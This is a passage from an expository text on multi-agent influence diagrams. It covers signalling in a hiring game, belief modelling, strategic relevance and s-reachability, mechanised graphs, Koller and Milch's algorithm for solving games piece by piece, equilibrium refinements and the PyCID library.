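3. The receiver's beliefs follow Bayes' rule whenever the message has positive probability. Otherwise they may be any distribution.

In the variation where every graduate is worth 4 to the employer, no belief about temperament could justify rejecting a graduate, so the second condition rules out the equilibrium in which nobody studies.

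That equilibrium survives in the original game. The employer may believe that an unexpected graduate has a probability of 0.5 of being hard-working, and rejecting the graduate is then the right choice. The same holds for any probability up to 0.6.

Such a belief is hard to defend. Lazy workers can never gain by studying, but hard workers would gain if the employer hired graduates. An employer who thought this through would conclude that graduates must be hard-working, and would hire them. Hard workers who expected this would study. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium doesn't require the employer to reason this way, though game theorists have proposed stricter definitions that do.

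Another approach assumes, as trembling-hand equilibrium does, that agents occasionally choose an option by mistake. Every option then has positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a belief, but that belief depends on how often each type of agent makes the mistake. If hard-working and lazy workers enrol by accident equally often, a graduate has an even chance of being hard-working. If hard-working workers do so twice as often, the probability is 2/3 and the employer should hire.

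### Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

The worker can do the employer's calculation to work out what the employer will believe. Milch and Koller (2000) turned this kind of calculation into a general method in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*.

Their program adds a true-or-false node to a Bayesian network for each statement about a belief, such as "the employer thinks it at least 60% likely that the worker is hard-working". It uses d-separation to find which of the agent's observations are relevant to the statement, and draws arrows from those observations to the new node. For each combination of those observations' values, it computes the posterior belief and sets the node to true if the belief reaches the threshold.

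In the hiring game, the new node has one parent, Degree. With rates of 0.9 and 0.3, the statement is true of graduates and false of everyone else, so its probability is 0.6. With rates of 0.9 and 0.7, the statement is never true. Since the new node works like any other, the program can then add nodes for other agents' beliefs about it.

Milch and Koller illustrate the method with an imaginary crisis. Iraq can buy anthrax, start developing a missile to deliver it, and attack a US air base. The United States has vaccinated its troops but has never run a controlled study of the vaccine. Iraq may have tested the vaccine. To develop the missile, Iraq would have to use an old plant that is prone to fire, and US satellites would see a fire there.

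An analyst might ask whether Iraq believes that, if it starts work on the missile, there is at least a 30% chance that the United States will become at least 90% sure Iraq has anthrax. To answer this, the program first builds a node for the American belief and then one for Iraq's belief about it.

A simpler statement is that Iraq, before deciding whether to attack, is at least 80% sure of causing high or medium casualties. By then Iraq has made five observations, but only two are relevant: whether the vaccine works and whether the missile is ready. The statement is true only if the vaccine doesn't work and the missile is ready. The model gives this a probability of 0.16, which rises to 0.8 if the vaccine doesn't work.

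These calculations need probabilities for Iraq's choices. Milch and Koller model Iraq's decisions as an influence diagram, solve it, and insert the optimal decision rules into the network, rather than asking an expert for the probabilities. They suppose that the vaccine works with probability 0.8 and that buying anthrax is rational for Iraq only if it has seen that the vaccine doesn't work.

The United States initially assigns a probability of 0.8 to the vaccine working. Its belief stays at or above 0.8 only if it sees no fire. A fire is strong evidence that Iraq has started work on the missile. Iraq would have no reason to do so without anthrax, and no reason to buy anthrax unless the vaccine had failed Iraq's test. The United States therefore learns about its own vaccine from a satellite picture, even though Iraq did not want to reveal anything.

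This inference is reliable only if its assumptions hold. The basic method assumes that everyone knows which variables Iraq has observed and what it wants. Milch and Koller show how to relax both assumptions by adding nodes, such as one for how reluctant Iraq is to deal with criminal weapons dealers. They also assume that the agents reason perfectly and start from the same probabilities. If the agents started from different probabilities, the model would have to include each agent's beliefs about the others' probabilities, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on without end. Foxabbott and colleagues later took up this problem.

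The method handles the beliefs of any number of agents but the decisions of only one, because with several decision-makers the program would have to choose between equilibria. If an agent assigns an event zero probability, the method treats every statement about what the agent believes given that event as false. This convention avoids dividing by zero, but it doesn't specify what the agent should believe if the event happens.

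### How much of the reasoning the diagram shows

In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) associate different kinds of reasoning with different patterns of paths in these diagrams, and identify four reasons an agent might care about a decision. The decision may affect the agent's payoff directly, influence what another agent wants to do, signal something, or control what another agent finds out. They prove that these four reasons cover every case, provided agents use strategies in which every distinction they make matters.

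*Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012) presents an algorithm that finds reasoning patterns by searching for paths in an influence diagram. In a game between a principal and an agent, it detects that the agent can signal its type to the principal through its choice of effort. The algorithm finds only the paths, and people wrote the explanation of each one. A path shows that a motive could operate, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned that way.

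A MAID gives the inputs to an agent's inference, and its induced network gives the belief an ideal reasoner would reach from them. The model omits the steps in between, the effort they take and the mistakes people make.

Computing a belief can take a very long time. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) points out that computing probabilities in a Bayesian network is PP-complete in general, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. The time needed grows exponentially with the graph's treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree, so inference is fast when the treewidth is small. An agent in a MAID is assumed to have the correct belief however long the calculation would take.

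Mistakes are also common, even in tiny diagrams. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another door that has no prize behind it. The contestant may then switch to the remaining door, which wins two times out of three. The opened door is a collider, since it depends on both the prize's location and the contestant's pick. Ellis and Spiegler (2026), in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, cite an experiment in which most people didn't switch. They suggest that people take account of the opened door but forget that their own pick limited the host's choice, so the two closed doors seem equally likely to hide the prize.

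Defenders of the diagrams can reply that a modeller can represent such limits. Fox and colleagues mention bounded rationality as a reason to allow agents who forget, which a modeller represents by removing information links. Hammond and colleagues allow agents who settle for a policy within some margin of the best one. If lazy workers study with probability 0.7, an employer who hires graduates loses 0.3 per applicant compared with rejecting everybody, so an employer who accepts any policy within 0.5 of the best might do either. A modeller can also set an agent's decision rule directly.

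These devices are useful, but they describe different agents. Suppose an employer hires nobody. It may have reasoned correctly, it may have failed to look at education, or it may have a fixed rule. The three explanations agree in the original conditions and come apart when conditions change:

| | Half of workers hard-working; lazy workers study with probability 0.7 | Half hard-working; lazy workers study with probability 0.3 | 70% hard-working; lazy workers study with probability 0.7 |
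|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons correctly | hires nobody | hires graduates | hires graduates |
| Doesn't look at education | hires nobody | hires nobody | hires everyone |
| Follows a fixed rule | hires nobody | hires nobody | hires nobody |

Some mistakes fit none of these descriptions. An employer might know that 90% of hard workers have degrees and conclude that 90% of graduates are hard-working. It has the right information and responds to changes in it, but its arithmetic is wrong. Hammond and colleagues' framework can include this employer, because a modeller can specify any relation between the game, the other agents' policies and the rule that an agent adopts. But the modeller has to know about the mistake beforehand, because it can't be predicted from the arrows.

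Ellis and Spiegler try to derive people's mistakes from the graph. In their model, a person makes inferences along only some of the graph's paths. One version allows two steps of inference from anything the person has observed and none from anything the person only supposes. This version fits an experiment on committee voting. A vote matters only if the other votes are split, so a voter should consider what a split would reveal about the others' information. Most voters failed to do this, but they did much better when they saw the other votes first.

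The model also makes new predictions. For example, suppose a person knows the sum of the first and second of three unknown numbers, and the sum of the second and third. Learning any one of the numbers is enough to work out the other two, so an ideal reasoner would find each equally useful. Ellis and Spiegler predict that people will get more from learning the second number, because each of the others is then a single subtraction away. Someone told the first number has to work out the second and then use that result to find the third.

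## What each agent selects: decision rules, and which decisions depend on which

In a MAID, each agent selects a decision rule for every decision it owns. The rule π_D for decision D gives the probability π_D(d | pa) of choosing option d in decision context pa. A rule is pure if all its probabilities are 0 or 1, and fully mixed if none of them is 0. Agent i's policy, πⁱ, is the set of rules for all its decisions, and π⁻ⁱ denotes the other agents' policies.

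An agent selects a whole rule rather than a single act, because the other agents' best choices depend on the whole rule. For example, a hard worker takes the degree under both "always study" and "study only if hard-working". But the employer gains 4 by hiring a graduate if only hard workers study, and loses 1 on average if everyone does, so what lazy workers would do affects whether the employer should hire a graduate, even a hard-working one.

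A worker has only one temperament, but the decision rule specifies a choice for each of the two. The worker's expected payoff is an average over the two, as if the worker had planned before learning their temperament.

### Best responses

Once the other agents' decision rules are fixed, their decisions behave like chance nodes, and the diagram becomes an ordinary influence diagram with one decision-maker. Suppose the employer hires only graduates. The worker can then treat Hire as a chance node that takes the value "hire" with probability 1 after a degree and 0 otherwise. The worker doesn't need to consider the employer's payoffs, because the rule determines what the employer will do.

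A policy πⁱ is a best response to π⁻ⁱ if

EUᵢ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ EUᵢ(ρⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) for every policy ρⁱ that agent i could adopt.

A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's policy is a best response to the others. A rule for a single decision is optimal if the agent cannot gain by changing it while all other rules, including the agent's rules for its other decisions, stay fixed. For an agent with one decision, this is the same as a best response. An agent with several decisions may have to change two rules at once to gain anything. For example, a student might benefit from enrolling on a course and sitting the exam, but gain nothing by enrolling if they plan to skip the exam, or by changing that plan if they don't enrol.

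Koller and Milch show that one can find an optimal rule one context at a time. Let U_D be the agent's own utility nodes that are descendants of D. The agent's other payoffs don't matter here, because the decision cannot affect them. In each context pa with positive probability, an optimal rule uses only options d that maximise

the sum, over each utility node U in U_D and each combination pa_U of values of U's parents, of P^π(pa_U | d, pa) × U(pa_U).

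For a lazy worker facing an employer who hires only graduates, this sum is −1 for studying and 0 for not studying. Other agents' rules enter the formula only through the probabilities P^π, and the graphical test for strategic relevance uses this fact.

Fox and colleagues prove that, against fixed opponents, some pure policy always does at least as well as any randomised one, unless the agent is so absent-minded that it cannot tell whether it has already made a decision. In equilibrium, however, agents may have to randomise to avoid being predictable. In an example from Milch and Koller, a robot and a movie star choose between two restaurants at the same moment. The robot wants to eat at the same restaurant as the star, who wants to avoid the robot. In the only equilibrium, each picks either restaurant with equal probability. If the robot always went to the same one, the star would go to the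 other.

### The equilibria of the hiring game

The worker and the employer each have four pure rules, which gives 16 combinations. Each cell below lists the worker's expected payoff and then the employer's.

| | Hire everyone | Hire nobody | Hire only graduates | Hire only non-graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always study | 1, −1 | −4, 0 | 1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| Never study | 5, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, −1 |
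| Study only if hard-working | 4, −1 | −1, 0 | 1.5, 2 | 1.5, −3 |
| Study only if lazy | 2, −1 | −3, 0 | −0.5, −3 | −0.5, 2 |

The worker's best response to an employer's rule is the row with the highest first number in that rule's column. This is "never study" in every column except "hire only graduates", where it is "study only if hard-working". The employer's best response to a worker's rule is the column with the highest second number in that rule's row.

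Both agents play best responses in only two cells, which are the two equilibria from earlier. The payoffs are 1.5 and 2 if hard workers study, and 0 and 0 if nobody does.

Both agents would prefer the equilibrium with degrees. If nobody studies, there are no graduates, so the employer could switch to hiring them without losing anything, and hard workers would then have a reason to study. But the employer wouldn't gain by switching alone, so Nash equilibrium doesn't require it to.

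Mixed rules add only minor variations on the equilibrium in which nobody gets a degree. The employer can hire graduates with a probability of up to 0.4, because a 40% chance of a job worth 5 is worth 2, which is no more than a hard worker loses by getting a degree. There are no other equilibria, because either all hard workers study or none do. Lazy workers never gain by studying, so if any hard workers study, all graduates are hard-working and the employer hires them all. At most half of the non-graduates are then hard-working, so the employer rejects them all, and every hard worker does better by studying.

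### When one decision relies on another

In the table, each agent's best rule depends on the other's rule. Koller and Milch call this strategic relevance. Decision D relies on decision D′ if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal.

Degree relies on Hire, since "study only if hard-working" is optimal if the employer hires only graduates but not if it hires nobody. Hire also relies on Degree, since "hire only graduates" is optimal when only hard workers study but loses 1 when everyone studies.

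The definition needs a refinement for contexts that never arise. Suppose the employer can see temperament as well as education. It always loses 6 by hiring a lazy graduate, so its best choice in each context doesn't depend on how workers behave. But if lazy workers never study, a rule that hires lazy graduates still counts as optimal, because there are none to hire. If lazy workers start studying, the same rule stops being optimal, so the unrefined definition would imply that Hire relies on Degree.

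In their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues include an extra condition to deal with such cases. D relies on D′ only if the rule at D would still fail under the second profile after the agent had corrected it in contexts that never arose under the first. Here the employer can correct its rule for lazy graduates in advance, so Hire doesn't rely on Degree. (The printed condition refers to contexts that never arise under the second profile. Corrections there cannot change the expected payoff, so the condition would have no effect.)

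### Finding reliance from the graph

Checking the definition directly would mean comparing an unlimited number of policy profiles. Koller and Milch's test, called s-reachability, needs only the arrows. To test whether D relies on D′:

1. Add a dummy parent to D′, which represents the choice of rule there.
2. Treat D, and everything the agent observes at D, as observed.
3. Use d-separation to look for an open path from the dummy parent to any utility node in U_D, meaning one of the agent's own payoffs that D can affect.

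If there is an open path, D′ is s-reachable from D. If every path is blocked, changing the rule at D′ cannot change the probabilities in the formula for an optimal rule at D, so the agent at D can ignore the rule at D′.

The node called Study rule, used earlier to explain signalling, was a dummy parent of this kind. An open path led from it through Degree and Temperament to the employer's payoff, so Degree is s-reachable from Hire. For the other direction, one adds a node called Hire rule with an arrow into Hire, and treats Temperament and Degree as observed. The path

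Hire rule → Hire → worker's payoff

passes through neither of them, so it is open, and Hire is s-reachable from Degree.

The worker needs to know the employer's rule to predict what the employer will do after seeing the degree, while the employer needs to know the worker's rule to interpret a degree it has already seen.

A relevance graph records these results, with a node for each decision and an arrow from each decision to those it relies on. In the hiring game, arrows run both ways between Degree and Hire, forming a cycle, because each agent needs the other's rule to work out its own. If they choose separately, hard workers may study in the hope of a job while the employer, expecting nobody to study, hires nobody. The worker then gets −1 on average and the employer 0. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns of the same kind of mismatch when the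 relevance graph has a cycle and learning agents look for their rules individually.

If the employer also observes temperament, the diagram gains an arrow from Temperament to Hire. This blocks the path from Study rule through Degree and Temperament. All the other paths are blocked too, so Hire no longer relies on Degree. The worker still needs to know the employer's rule, which leaves a single arrow in the relevance graph, from Degree to Hire. One can now find the employer's rule first, which is to hire hard workers and reject lazy ones, and then the worker's, which is never to study. Algorithms for larger games also use the relevance graph to choose which decisions to solve first.

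Published relevance graphs differ in arrow direction, which doesn't affect whether they contain cycles. Koller and Milch (2001) and Hammond and colleagues (2021) draw arrows from each decision to the decisions it relies on. Koller and Milch reversed the arrows in 2003. Milch and Koller explain that the reversal makes the parents in a relevance graph more like the parents in a Bayesian network.

### Five small games

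Koller and Milch apply the test to five diagrams, each with two agents who make one decision apiece. Together, the diagrams show which features of a game create reliance between decisions and which remove it.

In the simplest case, one agent moves, the other sees the move and responds, and each agent's payoff depends on both moves. Hammond and colleagues give an example in which two taxis choose which of two hotels to wait outside. The second taxi can see where the first has stopped, so it doesn't need to know the decision rule the first used. But the first taxi's best choice depends on the second's decision rule. If the first knows that the second will always wait outside the expensive hotel, it should wait outside the cheap one.

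An agent may not need to see the other's move if it sees the move's relevant effects. In another of the diagrams, one agent's move influences a chance event, and the other agent sees the event but not the move. The second agent's payoff depends on the move only through that event, so its decision doesn't rely on the first agent's. Similarly, Bob can decide whether to call a tree doctor without knowing how likely Alice was to poison his tree, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and once he knows that, whether it was poisoned doesn't change its chance of dying.

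If two agents move simultaneously and each agent's payoff depends on both moves, each decision relies on the other, as with the robot and the movie star. Simultaneous moves don't always produce such a cycle. Koller and Milch's next diagram omits the arrow from one agent's decision to the other agent's payoff. If the movie star didn't care where the robot ate, the star could choose a restaurant without considering the robot's decision rule, but the robot would still need to know the star's.

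In the last diagram, the card game, the second player sees the first player's bet but not the card. Unlike in the taxi game, the second player also needs to know the first player's rule for betting. If the first player bets only on good cards, a bet shows that the card is good, which is bad for the second player, but a bet from someone who bets on every card gives no information about it. Seeing a move therefore removes the need to know the rule behind it only if the move isn't also evidence about something hidden that matters.

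The story of Alice and Bob combines these patterns. Alice's decision whether to poison the tree relies on Bob's decision about the doctor and on her own later decision about the patio. The patio decision relies on Bob's because Alice sees whether the doctor comes but not how the tree is doing, and what she can infer about the tree from a visit depends on the conditions under which Bob would call the doctor. Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's. The relevance graph therefore has three arrows and no cycle, although neither agent sees everything the other sees.

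As the patio example shows, a decision can rely on another decision by the same agent. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) restates the test for models with only one agent. In one example, a consumer lives for two periods and divides spending between them. In the second period, the best rule is to spend everything left, regardless of the rule the consumer followed in the first. But the best amount to spend in the first period depends on the second-period rule, since saving is pointless if the consumer will leave the money unspent.

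### What the test guarantees

Koller and Milch prove that s-reachability is sound, meaning that if D′ is not s-reachable from D, then D does not rely on D′, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that if D′ is s-reachable from D, then D relies on D′ in at least one game with the same graph.

Even when D′ is s-reachable from D, completeness guarantees only that D relies on D′ in some game with the same graph, which may not be the game being studied. If the employer never looks at education, the diagram has no arrow from Degree to Hire, but the path from Hire rule through Hire to the worker's payoff is still open, so Hire is s-reachable from Degree. A degree now lowers the worker's payoff by 2 or 6 and has no effect on their chance of getting the job, so the best rule is never to study, whatever the employer does. Degree therefore doesn't rely on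 Hire in this game, but it could in another game with the same graph, for instance if graduates earned a higher salary once hired. Studying would then be worthwhile only for workers who were likely enough to get the job.

A more detailed diagram can sometimes remove such a false alarm. If the worker's payoff is split into the value of the job and the cost of the degree, only the cost is a descendant of Degree. No path connects Hire rule to the cost, so Hire is no longer s-reachable from Degree. The split diagram represents the same game, but it also shows that the payoff is the sum of two parts, which the test can use.

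No test that uses only the graph could be more precise than this one, because any such test must give the same result for every game with that graph and so cannot rule out a dependence that exists in one of them. With Shachter's Bayes-Ball algorithm, finding everything that one decision may rely on takes time proportional to the number of nodes, and finding the whole relevance graph takes time proportional to the square of that number.

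The test examines decisions in pairs. Koller and Milch show that this is enough, because rules that don't matter individually can't matter jointly. One can get from any policy profile to any other by changing one rule at a time. If D relies on none of the decisions whose rules change, no step affects which rule is best at D, so all the changes together don't either.

### The mechanised graph

A relevance graph includes only decisions, but an agent's best rule also depends on the probabilities and payoffs of the game. The mechanised graph, which Hammond and colleagues introduced in 2023, shows both kinds of dependence together. It gives every node in the original diagram an extra parent, called a mechanism node, which represents the decision rule for a decision node and the table of probabilities or payoffs for a chance or utility node.

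Arrows also run between mechanism nodes, from a mechanism to each decision rule that relies on it. They point in the opposite direction to the arrows in the relevance graph, where Degree → Hire means that Degree relies on Hire. The s-reachability test determines which of them to draw, with the dummy parent now added to any node, not just a decision. In the hiring game it gives these results:

| Mechanism | Arrow to the worker's rule? | Arrow to the employer's rule? |
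|---|---|---|
| Probability of each temperament | no | yes |
| Worker's payoffs | yes | no |
| Employer's payoffs | no | yes |
| Worker's rule | – | yes |
| Employer's rule | yes | – |

The proportion of lazy workers matters to the employer but not directly to the worker, who already knows their own temperament. This proportion and the employer's payoffs can affect whether workers study, but only by changing the employer's rule.

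The arrows between mechanisms can form a cycle, as they do here between the two rules, although the original diagram can never contain one. Only the choice of rules is circular. The worker still studies before the employer decides, so the events don't cause each other in a circle. A mechanised graph can also represent a change to a rule separately from a change to a single act, which matters for causal questions about games.

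Hammond and colleagues add a description of how each agent picks its rule. They use a relation rather than a function because an agent may have several equally good rules. For example, when nobody studies, "hire nobody" and "hire only graduates" are both best responses for the employer. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) instead uses functions, which assign exactly one rule to each setting of the mechanisms that the rule depends on. The whole model can still have several solutions, because the dependences may be circular.

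The arrows also depend on what counts as a good rule. If agents need only play best responses, as in a Nash equilibrium, a mechanism can matter just by changing which contexts arise. Suppose the employer hires only graduates and there are no lazy workers. "Always study" is then as good for the worker as "study only if hard-working", because the instruction for lazy workers never applies. The worker's rule therefore depends on the probability of each temperament, and the graph gains an arrow. The graph also keeps the cycle between the two rules when the employer can see temperament, because a rule that hires lazy graduates is a best response as long as there are none. The s-reachability test leaves out both dependencies because it assumes that agents choose sensibly even in contexts that never arise. Hammond and colleagues show that this assumption corresponds to subgame perfect equilibrium.

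## Solving the game piece by piece, and how hard that is

A decision's best rule depends only on the rules at the decisions it relies on. Koller and Milch use this to divide a large game into smaller ones and solve them in order. Their algorithm generalises backward induction, which solves a game from its last move to its first, but it orders the decisions by the relevance graph instead of by time.

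1. Draw the relevance graph, using s-reachability to place the arrows.
2. Put two decisions in the same group if one can follow arrows from each to the other. A decision that lies on no cycle forms a group of its own.
3. Order the groups so that each comes after every group it relies on. This is always possible, because groups that relied on each other in a cycle would form a single group.
4. Give every decision an arbitrary starting rule in which each option has a positive probability.
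5. Take the groups in order. If a group has one decision, choose the best option in each context. If it has several, convert it into a game tree and use a standard solver to find a Nash equilibrium.
6. Fix the resulting rules, which turns the group's decisions into chance nodes, and go on to the next group.

While the algorithm works on one group, some decisions outside it still have their arbitrary starting rules. This does no harm, because nothing in the group relies on those rules.

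This method doesn't help with the hiring game, because Degree and Hire rely on each other. They form one group, so the solver has to handle the whole game at once.

### The poisoned tree

In Koller and Milch's Tree Killer example, the story of Alice and Bob, each of the three decisions forms its own group. The following numbers are illustrative. The tree gets sick with probability 0.8 if poisoned and 0.1 if not. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if a doctor treats it, while a healthy tree always survives. Bob values a living tree at 10 and pays 3 for the doctor. Net of building costs, the patio gives Alice 6 if the tree dies and −2 if it survives. The poison costs her 1.

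Bob's decision relies on neither of Alice's, so the algorithm starts with it. If the tree is sick, calling the doctor gives Bob 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, and not calling gives 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the tree is healthy, calling only lowers his payoff by 3. Bob therefore calls the doctor exactly when the tree is sick, and the algorithm replaces his decision with a chance node that follows this rule.

The patio decision comes next. Alice knows whether she poisoned the tree and whether the doctor came. If the doctor came, she can infer that the tree is sick and has a 0.5 chance of dying, so her expected payoff from building is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2 = 2. If the doctor didn't come, the tree is healthy and building gives her −2. She should therefore build if the doctor comes, whether or not she poisoned the tree.

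The algorithm then solves Alice's decision about whether to poison the tree. Poisoning it gives her 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 0.6, and leaving it alone gives her 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she poisons it. The game has 128 combinations of deterministic rules, but the algorithm only compares two options in each of seven contexts.

Alice decides whether to build the patio after Bob decides whether to call the tree doctor, so backward induction in order of time would start with the patio. But that decision can't be solved first, because it relies on Bob's rule for calling the doctor. The doctor makes the tree more likely to survive, yet Alice is more inclined to build after a visit, because Bob calls the doctor only when the tree is sick. If Bob called the doctor every year as a routine, Alice would learn nothing from a visit.

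### Why the proof needs perfect recall

The algorithm finds rules one group at a time, but in a Nash equilibrium no agent can gain by changing any number of its own rules at once. Alice's two decisions are in different groups, so the solution also requires that she couldn't gain by changing both rules together. Koller and Milch prove that agents with perfect recall can't gain from such a change.

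At each later decision, an agent with perfect recall observes what it chose earlier and everything it knew then. These observations block every path from the earlier decision's rule to the payoffs that the later decision can affect, so the later decision never relies on the earlier one.

If every rule in the agent's policy is optimal, the agent cannot raise its payoff by changing several of them. The last decision whose rule has changed doesn't rely on the earlier ones, so its original rule is still the best one, and restoring it cannot lower the payoff. The remaining changes can be undone in the same way, from last to first, so the original policy is at least as good as the changed one. Koller and Milch apply the same argument to whole groups to show that the algorithm's output is an equilibrium.

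Suppose enrolling on a course costs a student 1, sitting the exam costs 1, and doing both earns a qualification worth 5. By exam day, the student has forgotten whether they enrolled. "Don't enrol" and "skip the exam" are then each the best rule given the other, although changing both would gain the student 3. The proof fails here because the best rule for the exam depends on the rule for enrolling.

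Even a student who remembers enrolling could end up with a bad pair of rules, never enrolling and skipping the exam if enrolled. If the student never enrols, the exam rule doesn't affect the payoff, and given that exam rule, there is no point in enrolling. The starting rules in step 4 prevent this. When the algorithm solves the exam decision, the student still enrols with some probability, so it chooses the rule that an enrolled student sits the exam.

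### A road with 34 plots

Koller and Milch tested the algorithm on their road example. Each owner sees what stands immediately to the north, so the owner's decision relies only on the decisions for the plot across the road and the plot immediately to the south. Each group is a pair of owners who face each other across the road. The algorithm starts with the southernmost pair and works north, the reverse of the order in which the road reaches the plots.

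The experiment used three types of building and three kinds of suitability for each plot. Koller and Milch converted each pair's game into a small tree and solved it with Gambit. With four plots, the tree for the whole game has only 6,561 endpoints, but standard solvers worked from a table with an entry for every combination of the owners' deterministic rules. The two northern owners have 3³ rules each and the two southern owners have 3²⁷ each, so the table would need 3⁶⁰ entries, or about 4.2 × 10²⁸.

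The algorithm's running time grew only polynomially with the number of plots. It solved a road with 34 plots, whose full tree has 3⁶⁸ endpoints, in about 1 hour and 21 minutes. The tree for each pair needs to branch on at most six quantities: the two buildings to the north, the two owners' private information and their two choices. Each tree therefore has at most 3⁶ = 729 endpoints, however long the road is, and the trees for all 17 pairs have fewer than 12,000 endpoints in total.

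How much work this saves depends on what the owners can see. If no owner could see the plots to the north, each would also have to anticipate what the owners of those plots would do, and the whole road would form a single group.

### Subgames in a diagram

Hammond and colleagues formally define these separately solvable parts as subgames. A subgame is built on a set of nodes that meets two conditions. The set must contain every node on any directed path between two of its members. It must also contain every node whose decision rule, probabilities or payoffs could matter to a decision in the set, according to the same graphical test that determines the arrows of a mechanised graph. Nodes outside the set may have arrows into it, and each combination of those nodes' values gives a separate game to solve.

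In the example of the two taxis choosing between hotels, the second taxi's decision and payoff form a subgame, with one version for each place the first taxi might have stopped. The game tree has the same subgames, as it does for every game in which agents take turns and see everything that has already happened.

When something is hidden, the diagram can have more subgames than the tree, as in the variation where every graduate is worth 4 to the employer. A subgame of a tree must include everything that follows its starting position and cannot split an information set, but a subgame of a diagram can omit a hidden fact that is irrelevant to its decisions.

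A diagram's subgame can also omit later moves. If the worker studied purely for pleasure and didn't care about the job, one could solve Degree without Hire, even though the employer moves afterwards. Hammond and colleagues give an example of a two-decision game whose diagram has four subgames smaller than the whole game, while its tree has none.

### Choosing among equilibria

Even a small game can have many Nash equilibria. Vonk and colleagues find eight in their example of a state that tries to deter an attack. Refinements are stricter definitions of equilibrium that exclude some of them. Hammond and colleagues extend two refinements from game trees to diagrams.

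The taxi game has three equilibria in deterministic rules:

| First taxi stops at | Second taxi's rule | Subgame perfect? |
|---|---|---|
| expensive hotel | take whichever hotel is free | yes |
| cheap hotel | always take the expensive hotel | no |
| expensive hotel | always take the cheap hotel | no |

If the first taxi is already outside the expensive hotel, the second gets 3 by going to the cheap one and 2 by joining the first. If the second taxi's rule is to always go to the expensive hotel, it is threatening to reduce the first taxi's payoff even though this would also reduce its own. Nash equilibrium allows this threat because the first taxi stays away from the expensive hotel, so the second never has to carry it out.

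Subgame perfection excludes the threat, because it applies even to subgames that the agents never reach. It also excludes the rule of always taking the cheap hotel, because the second taxi would do better at the expensive one if the first taxi had stopped at the cheap one. Solving the second taxi's decision in both contexts, and then the first taxi's, gives the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

Trembling-hand perfection instead tests an equilibrium against mistakes. One sets a small minimum probability for every option in every context and finds an equilibrium of the game with these limits. A policy profile is trembling-hand perfect if these equilibria approach it for some way of shrinking the minimums to zero. In the taxi game, the first taxi would sometimes stop at the expensive hotel by accident. The second taxi would lose 1 whenever it carried out its threat, so the threat would not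 be a best response, however rare the accidents.

This test can also exclude equilibria in games with no smaller subgames, such as the cyber-attack game between two governments. Hammond and colleagues' version has one equilibrium in which both sides attack and another in which neither does. Attacking is as good as holding back if the other side holds back, and better if the other side attacks. Even the slightest chance that the other side will attack therefore makes attacking the best choice, so only the equilibrium in which both attack is trembling-hand perfect, though both sides then suffer damage.

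In the hiring game, neither subgame perfection nor trembling-hand perfection excludes the equilibrium in which nobody studies. The two decisions rely on each other, so no smaller subgame contains either of them, and subgame perfection adds no constraint. Trembling-hand perfection requires only that some pattern of mistakes support the equilibrium. If hard-working and lazy workers study by mistake equally often, the employer is right to reject an unexpected graduate, so this pattern supports it.

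### PyCID

Hammond and colleagues released PyCID, an open-source Python library for working with these diagrams. A user who enters only the nodes and arrows can draw the relevance graph, list the subgames and check for Pfeffer and Gal's reasoning patterns. To compute equilibria, the user must also supply the probabilities, options and payoffs.

The library uses a version of Koller and Milch's algorithm that finds every subgame perfect equilibrium in which the agents use deterministic rules. It starts with the smallest subgames and works towards the whole game. When two options are equally good for an agent, the algorithm continues the calculation separately for each, so it doesn't miss any of these equilibria.

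When decisions depend on each other, PyCID can convert the game into a tree for Gambit to solve. Hammond and colleagues recommend converting one group of interdependent decisions at a time, because the tree then branches only on those decisions and what the agents observe when making them. According to their analysis, this is never slower than solving a tree of the entire game and is often exponentially faster.

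### Following an equilibrium through a cyclic group

A group whose decisions rely on each other still needs a general method for finding equilibria. *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025) summarises how hard this is when a game is written as a table of payoffs. For two players with directly opposed interests, algorithms can find an equilibrium in polynomial time. In other games, even approximating one is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in a class where a solution always exists, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

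Koller and Milch left open whether an algorithm could use the structure of the diagram inside a group. In *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011) showed that it could. They adapted a method that the economists Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson had developed for tables and trees.

The method first adds a bonus to each agent's payoff for each of its options, regardless of what the other agents do. If the bonuses are large enough, they outweigh the original payoffs, and the only equilibrium is for each agent to choose the option with its largest bonus. The method then gradually reduces the bonuses and adjusts the strategies to keep them in equilibrium. When the bonuses reach zero, the strategies are an equilibrium of the original game.

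At every stage the strategies satisfy

σ = R(σ + V(σ) + λb).

Here σ lists the probabilities in all the agents' strategies, V(σ) lists the payoff from switching to each option, b lists the bonuses, and λ falls from 1 to 0. The function R replaces any list of numbers with the nearest list of valid probabilities. If the options in use all have equal payoffs and no unused option has a higher one, adding the payoffs and bonuses to σ and then applying R gives back σ. For an agent with several decisions, each option is a whole sequence of observations and choices.

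In the hiring game, the initial bonuses determine which equilibrium the method finds. Giving bonuses to hard workers for studying, to lazy workers for not studying, and to the employer for hiring only graduates leads to the equilibrium with degrees. Giving bonuses to workers for never studying and to the employer for rejecting everybody can lead to the other equilibrium.

The slowest part of each step is calculating how a change in one agent's strategy affects the other agents' payoffs. In a game tree, this requires summing over the endpoints, whose number can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Blum and colleagues get the same quantities by inference in the induced Bayesian network. They divide the network into overlapping clusters of variables, and the running time depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster. If that size stays constant as agents join the game, each step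 takes time proportional to at most the cube of the game's size, but there is no known limit on the number of steps.

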